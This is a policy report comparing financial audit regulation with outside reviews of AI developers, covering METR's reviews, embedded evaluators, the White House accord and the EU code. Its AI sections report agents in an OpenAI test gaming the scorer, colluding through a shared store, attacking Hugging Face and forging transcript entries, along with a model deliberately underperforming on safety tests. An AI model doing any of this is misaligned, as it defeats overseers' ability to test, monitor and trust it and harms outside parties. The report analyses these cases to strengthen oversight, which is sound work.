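In August 2026 the PCAOB was also about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

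### Does inspection improve audits?

Falling deficiency rates would not prove that inspection works, since nobody knows what the rates would have been without it. A comparison group is hard to find in the United States, because the Act exposed every auditor of a public company to inspection and changed much else at the same time.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need a registered auditor, but some governments barred PCAOB inspectors from their territory. The PCAOB could not inspect China-based firms, for example, until 2022.

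Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a client might not survive, more often than auditors in countries closed to inspection. They also reported more material weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of having manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups before inspections began, so the auditors in closed countries were probably not worse to begin with. The effect appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

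However, governments did not bar inspectors at random, and countries that barred them may have changed in other ways over the same years. One of Lamoreaux's measures, the going-concern opinion, is also doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, used PCAOB inspection data and found that audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to have deficiencies. He suggests that the warning works as a disclaimer, perhaps because an auditor who has warned investors feels less need to collect evidence. Lamoreaux's other two results do not depend on this measure.

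DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied what auditing firms did after inspectors criticised them. In simplified form, their model was

chance of an adverse opinion = firm + year + b × deficiency rate + other factors

An adverse opinion here means the auditor reports that a client's internal controls are ineffective. The firm term removes lasting differences between auditing firms, and the year term removes changes that affected all of them. With both removed, b measures whether a firm became stricter relative to its rivals when inspectors reported more deficiencies in its work on internal controls.

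Criticised firms issued more adverse opinions. The extra ones went to clients with errors in their accounts at the time, which suggests the firms hadn't merely become more cautious and failed clients whose controls were sound. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work. The main objection to crediting inspection with these changes is that inspection results are not random. If a firm's clients were getting worse, inspectors might find more deficiencies and the firm might issue more adverse opinions, even if inspection changed nothing.

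Inspection seems to change how an audit firm works in general, rather than improving only the files that inspectors are likely to read. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. A foreign auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies too, beyond any effect of expecting a possible inspection.

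All three studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality, so they are better evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter than of how many false clearances it prevents. The Gujarat experiment could estimate the number of false clearances prevented because it used random assignment and backchecks.

### Wirecard: bank balances that no bank had confirmed

Germany also has a public regulator for auditors, which supervised EY, the Big Four firm that audited the payments company Wirecard. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist.

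The cash supposedly came from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East that processed payments where Wirecard had no licence, and a trustee supposedly held it in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf. The standard way to check a bank balance is to write to the bank and receive the answer directly, because a client can forge a statement. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not done this for the accounts supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore from 2016 to 2018, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

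The trustee's confirmation could not replace the bank's, because if he was part of the fraud, it was no more reliable than the company's own word. By the time EY audited the 2019 accounts, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks told EY that the documents were fake, and EY refused to sign off the accounts.

EY had good reason to look harder before then. The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in early 2019 it reported allegations of forged contracts at the Singapore office. EY still approved the 2018 accounts that April. In October 2019 the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had inflated sales through its partners. Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify that those sales were real.

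The German authorities initially sided with Wirecard. The financial regulator, BaFin, banned bets against Wirecard's shares for two months in 2019 and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists. The head of the audit regulator, APAS, lost his job after admitting that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work.

EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors as well as investors. TÜV Rheinland said much the same about PIP's implants. The defence has some force against a claim that EY should have uncovered the whole scheme, but it is weak on the bank balances, because asking the bank directly is a routine protection against forged documents.

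In April 2023, nearly three years after the collapse, APAS found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred EY in Germany from taking on new listed clients and other companies of public interest for two years, though EY could keep its existing clients. The ban was probably the heavier penalty, since €500,000 is small for a firm of EY's size.

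A 2021 law raised the limit on an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at listed companies from €4 million to €16 million. It also made audit committees compulsory at such companies. Wirecard had set one up only in 2019.

### BF Borgers: working papers with new dates

EY actually audited Wirecard but missed something essential. BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients, often did not do the required work. On 3 May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023.

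According to the SEC's order, staff copied working papers from a client's earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new, on the owner's instructions. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that the owner and a second reviewer never gave. DeepDelver's allegations about Delve are similar, but here a regulator with access to the files made the findings.

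The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing public companies. The fines come to about $9,300 per filing. If skipping the work saved the firm more than that on average, it would still have profited after paying the fines, so the ban was essential. The ban also hurt the clients, who had to find a new auditor quickly and pay for some of the work again.

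The 2002 reforms applied in full to this firm. Audit committees were responsible for hiring it, and the PCAOB listed it among eight mid-sized firms that it inspected in 2023. The average deficiency rate for the eight was 53%, a figure that doesn't show how bad the worst of them was. An inspector who compared this year's file with last year's would see the copying, but one who read only the current file might see a complete set of papers. The SEC was slow to stop the firm, acting more than three years after the first of the audits in the case, but a voluntary scheme without power to demand the files might not have stopped it at all.

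### Agreed rules, legal powers and a large profession

Inspectors can judge whether a company audit is deficient because detailed standards set out what evidence an auditor needs, and accounting rules define what counts as revenue or debt. The KPMG report links its Part I.A deficiencies to numbered auditing standards, and 15 of the 21 citations are to the standard on internal controls. Inspectors have much less basis for judging a certification audit when the certification standard requires only "adequate" measures.

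Punishment depends on the law, which requires companies to have audited accounts to stay listed. An auditor who loses the right to sign those accounts therefore loses the clients. But the PCAOB gained access to China-based firms only after Congress had threatened to remove their clients from American stock exchanges. Auditors can also challenge the PCAOB's powers in court. Perera (2026) reports in *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* that three accountants from Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB in November 2026 for requiring them to travel to Washington at their own expense.

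The system also needs many accountants, some to work as inspectors and others to take over when a regulator bans a firm. BF Borgers' clients could find replacements because plenty of firms audit small companies. Very few firms can audit a multinational bank, and a ban on one of the Big Four could leave hundreds of large companies without an auditor. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to avoid such a ban, which limits the penalties the largest firms risk. Drawing inspectors from the profession also creates problems, as the questions about former EY staff show.

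A certification scheme could adopt other parts of the system much more easily. It could forbid its auditors to sell advice to the members they check, and let a committee independent of a member's managers choose the auditor. It could also make access to working papers a condition of approval and publish its reviewers' findings. But it could not compel a bank to confirm a balance, and an auditor it expelled could still work for another scheme.

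## Outside reviews of AI developers: what reviewers have been shown

The law requires audit firms to give PCAOB inspectors their working papers on demand, but outsiders who review AI developers have mostly seen only what the developer agreed to show them. Some developers have shown them a lot, including internal documents and more than a thousand records of what AI agents did and wrote as they worked. But the developers had a large say in which questions the reviewers could pursue, and Anthropic at first kept the right to stop a review from being published.

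### Tests, risk reports and compliance

People use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work on AI. In a model test, outsiders give a model tasks or questions and record what it does. In a review of a risk report, they judge whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that its model is safe enough. In a compliance review, they check whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework. A developer can break its framework even if its model does well in every test, for instance by releasing the model before the promised safeguards are ready.

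Model tests have the longest record. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, lists 15 sets of published tests since March 2023 in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models it was testing. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers took no part. METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept access to models and free use of them.

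Developers also publish outsiders' results in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, summarises outside tests of a near-final version by Irregular and Apollo Research. In Irregular's tests, the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 53% of those at evading detection, but solved none of the challenges in a separate set of longer, multi-stage attacks. Apollo told the model to sabotage another model's training, and its best results over ten attempts averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. This test was short and simulated, and did not measure whether the model could hide sabotage from people who were watching for it.

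Alex Mallen told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure safety test results mean much outside the settings tested. Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to many agents working together.

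A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, much as factories prepare for an announced visit. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and that in some cases its written reasoning was explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability. Testers can look for this behaviour by reading the model's reasoning, as Apollo did, but the reasoning may not mention the test.

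None of METR's reviews described below was a compliance review. Watchdog groups and journalists have tried to check compliance from outside, mostly by comparing published frameworks with published safety reports. These comparisons can reveal a missing document, but they rarely show what happened inside the company.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR reviewed another in March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks.

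The most detailed example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. Anthropic focused on AI research because it understands that field best, and treated automation there as an early sign of automation in other fields.

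Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees did not at first choose the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". After contacting them, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

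METR considered the survey weak evidence for a "very low" risk. The most reassuring answer covered probabilities from zero to just under 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether it could rule out a danger level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers were worrying. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but METR had only summaries of those conversations.

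The sample was also small. Even if about 17% of the workforce disagreed with the rest, 16 employees chosen at random would all give the majority's answer about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR treated the sample size as a minor problem and was more concerned that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could still become dangerously fast.

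METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. That judgement of the evidence matters more than METR's agreement, and it resembles a PCAOB finding that an auditor signed without enough evidence.

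The review took about nine weeks. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document containing an internal review, some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research, and the survey questions. METR also drew on material from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the confidential evidence from the public.

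Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the arrangement was a pilot, could veto the whole review, but it did neither. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. That made the veto less dangerous, but METR still wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR published two versions of its review. In the original, METR (2026) listed as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 16. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR left the issue out of the updated version, which contains no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the original to readers. Publishing both versions let readers see a mistake that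 Anthropic had a chance to fix.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

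OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

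OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions were about the models and their instructions, actions and reasoning. They did not cover the agents' use of similar message boards since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

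The last omission matters a lot for judging OpenAI. In a letter sent on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused the company of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Because this accusation concerns OpenAI's safeguards, the METR investigation could neither support nor refute it.

Within its limits, the investigation was detailed. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts (full records of an agent's actions and reasoning), chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied transcripts from a much larger set of agents that had used the main message board. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board, and spoke in some depth with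 nine OpenAI researchers.

They also checked whether OpenAI had left anything out. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had held back a large batch of transcripts, many of those agents would have been missing. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would be difficult to remove agents from one without leaving traces in the other.

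Shortly after the attack, METR described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require, according to The Decoder. The investigators got some of what METR described.

| What METR wants | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated the other, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
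| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The examples the team found were obvious, small-scale trials, but a skilful forgery would be harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the software store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

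Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so the team gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These copies overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The team checked what it could by hand. It found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

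METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators said that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

They also admitted that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage a company from inviting outsiders in after its next accident. This pressure influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. For an unpaid reviewer whose work depends on access, the risk of losing it could matter as much as the risk of losing a client's fees did for a strict auditor in Gujarat.

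OpenAI published its own account on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The METR team had not seen that account or checked its claims, so METR's work is no reason to trust OpenAI's description of its own response.

### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By late November both companies had signed agreements, but only Anthropic's agreement with METR came close to the promise.

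Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary considerably, even within Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
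|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

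Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will look for evidence that models have tried to work covertly against their developers, that training encouraged them to, or that OpenAI's monitoring would miss such attempts. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that outsiders might soon find it difficult to verify safety claims about these risks without deeper access.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources it considers necessary for a particular assessment, whereas an employee can come across a problem nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so access may widen.

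Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but weakens the kind of evidence that exposed false records in clothing factories.

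Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and an evaluator would have trouble measuring how much they leave out.

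Payment is a bigger concern with Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that no one who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. TÜV SÜD had a similar conflict at Brumadinho, where it sold Vale advice on the dam it was certifying.

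Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. A bank cannot choose its regulator or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, whereas Anthropic chose METR and a later management could choose somebody else.

### Two alleged breaches

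California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to mislead people about whether they are complying. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the National Law Review.

The first public dispute under the law came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both positions. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

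OpenAI replies that this protection is necessary only when a model combines high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It says GPT-5.3-Codex did not show such autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. It concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous and says it clarified this in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thinks the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed the framework before the release if it did not intend to follow it.

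OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in its two decisions. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cyber level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, yet it treated the lack of a positive result as sufficient reason not to add the safeguards. This isn't necessarily a breach, since a framework can set different burdens of proof for different risks, but OpenAI should explain the difference.

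A compliance review of this release could have missed the problem if its scope had been too narrow. If OpenAI had asked only whether the model went through its testing and approval process, the reviewer could have answered yes without considering the disputed safeguards.

With a wider scope, the reviewer would have needed the autonomy tests, the experts' reasons for their judgement and a list of the safeguards actually in place. OpenAI had also written in its public system card that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve without reaching the level that matters, but a reviewer who read this should have asked how OpenAI knew that this model had not reached it.

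Deciding whether OpenAI had breached its framework would probably have been the hardest step, because the same evidence shows no breach under OpenAI's reading of the framework and a serious one under the Midas Project's. OpenAI wrote the rule, so it knows what it intended, but it also has an interest in the answer. A reviewer who found a breach might still have been unable to report it if the contract gave OpenAI a veto or let it remove the test results behind the finding.

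The complaint alleges a breach, which has not been established. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety and transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

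If the public can already use a model, the same people are exposed to its risks whatever the company calls it, though Google has a point that companies need to be able to try out unfinished models. A compliance review would have missed the issue if its scope started with the model's final release. Otherwise, it would have needed little evidence, because anyone could compare the dates.

Some serious incidents may not break the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement provisions. A reviewer who cleared OpenAI under those provisions would have been correct, but the finding would have offered little reassurance. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

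### When the developer rewrites the standard

An AI developer that finds its safety framework too demanding can change it. Anthropic had promised in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

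The same conduct could therefore break the policy in January and comply with it in March. Compliance reviewers have to use the version in force at the time, but they can also say what has changed and whether an earlier version would have led to a different finding. Without that information, someone reading a series of clean reviews could miss a steady fall in the standard.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep has little value. But a developer has the strongest reason to accept this argument just when the promise becomes hard to keep. Better Cotton's growers also had a say in their Brazilian standard through their association, but no single farm could rewrite it before an audit.

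The new policy also gave outsiders more to examine, because it relies on regular risk reports like the one METR reviewed. However, publishing a criticism does not oblige Anthropic to act on it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed that report, though Anthropic later arranged for SecureBio to review one chapter.

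SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, after a material change, to publish the new version within 30 days with their reasons. This lets people see that a rule has changed, but the law doesn't stop a developer from weakening it.

### What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 cover

AI developers also hold ordinary certificates, which are much closer to the audits in the first section of this report. ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to define responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, and audit itself. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified it under this standard, and Google Cloud is also certified. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports.

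An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a working system for managing AI risks within the certificate's stated scope. The standard does not specify how capable a model may become before its developer must delay it, and certification does not show that the thresholds in the developer's safety framework are adequate. A company could meet the standard with a cautious or permissive framework, provided it manages its risks as the standard requires.

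METR's finding that the evidence in one Anthropic risk report was inadequate therefore doesn't make Anthropic's certificate a false clearance. Nor does the Hugging Face attack show that OpenAI's SOC 2 report was wrong. That report could be wrong if it covered the test environment that failed and the auditor said the environment's controls worked, but a SOC 2 report usually covers the systems that serve customers.

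## Audit rules for AI developers: who would choose, pay and check the auditor

Six American technology companies have promised, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors for their AI safety controls by the end of 2026. The accord leaves it almost entirely to the companies to choose, pay and supervise the auditors. The European Union has stronger powers, including the power to evaluate models itself.

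### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, according to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

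1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
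4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The external auditor therefore examines controls that the company designed. A company with undemanding controls could get a clean report, as long as those controls work as intended. The commitments do not mention safety frameworks, so an audit under the accord does not have to be a compliance review.

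According to National Law Review, the accord also does not define who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs or which testing methods to use. It does not require anyone to publish the results, gives no government agency a role in approving auditors, and does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Such gaps are normal in a one-page document, but most of the audits in earlier sections went wrong on these points.

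On 3 December, government officials and the companies met to set dates. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also covers the roadmaps.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor. Announce a process for introducing internal controls, and draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
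| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls. "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably use. If it hired the auditor in late December, the board committee would review compliance before the auditor had time to do much work. The committee may not have met when the auditor is hired, so managers could choose the auditor whose reports the committee is supposed to oversee. A company could prevent this by letting the committee choose the auditor and approve the contract, as American law requires for audits of company accounts.

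The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but in the December statement the auditor is hired "to monitor model safety". A firm could assess controls by testing them and checking records every few months, while monitoring model safety sounds like continuous work on the models themselves.

The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards to audit their internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They know the most about their own systems, so they should help write the standards. But if nobody else has a vote, they will be in the same position as Brazil's cotton growers, whose association owned the standard their farms had to meet.

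### Auditors named so far

OpenAI has named four assessors and linked them to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitment to independent checks of its safety controls. The previous section described Apollo Research's part. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

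Goodfire, the fourth, will study the inner workings of models during training and help to debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is a good sign. But the chance of selling the company to a client at such a price would give an assessor's owners a larger conflict of interest than an audit fee would.

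OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That leaves out much of the accord's list, notably biosecurity and chemical threats, though the further assessments OpenAI plans may cover them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. A company has to check the people it lets into its most sensitive systems, so it is reasonable for it to veto somebody with a security problem. A veto without stated reasons is more worrying, because a company could use it to exclude the researcher most critical of it.

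OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise a company could hold back an embarrassing finding by taking a long time over the repair.

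Anthropic's evaluators, described in the previous section, include METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In September Anthropic also announced an eight-week METR investigation into four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026).

### The European code and the Commission's own evaluations

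The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply to these developers whether or not they sign.

The code's safety and security chapter comes much closer to a compliance review than the accord does. A developer must write a safety framework and assess at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, recording any departures and the reasons for them. The developer does this assessment itself and sends it to the EU's AI Office. For model testing, however, it must use qualified independent evaluators in addition to running its own tests.

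A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because so few evaluators are available. It also gives a developer that dislikes outside testing little reason to help new evaluators get started.

Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

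| | White House accord | EU code of practice | Commission evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company's own controls, with minimum standards due in January 2027 | The code and the developer's own framework | The AI Act |
| Scope | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Tests of models for severe risks | One model's compliance, or its systemic risks |
| Access | Not stated | Enough for the evaluator to do the tests | Whatever the Commission requests, including source code |
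| Who selects the auditor | The company | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays | Not stated | Not stated, but presumably the developer | The Commission |
| Who oversees the auditor | The company's board committee | No dedicated body, though the AI Office receives the reports | The Commission |
| Publication | Not required | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None under the code itself, but the Act's fines apply | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
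| Penalty for a false report by the auditor | None | None | None specific to the experts |

The last row matters most for the accuracy of audits. In Europe, a developer that breaks the rules risks a large fine, but an evaluator that wrongly clears it mainly risks its own reputation. The Commission could still use its power as a backcheck by testing the same model soon after a private evaluator does. But the Act allows these tests without requiring them, so the threat will be weak if the Commission rarely runs them.

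### Two Californian proposals about the auditors themselves

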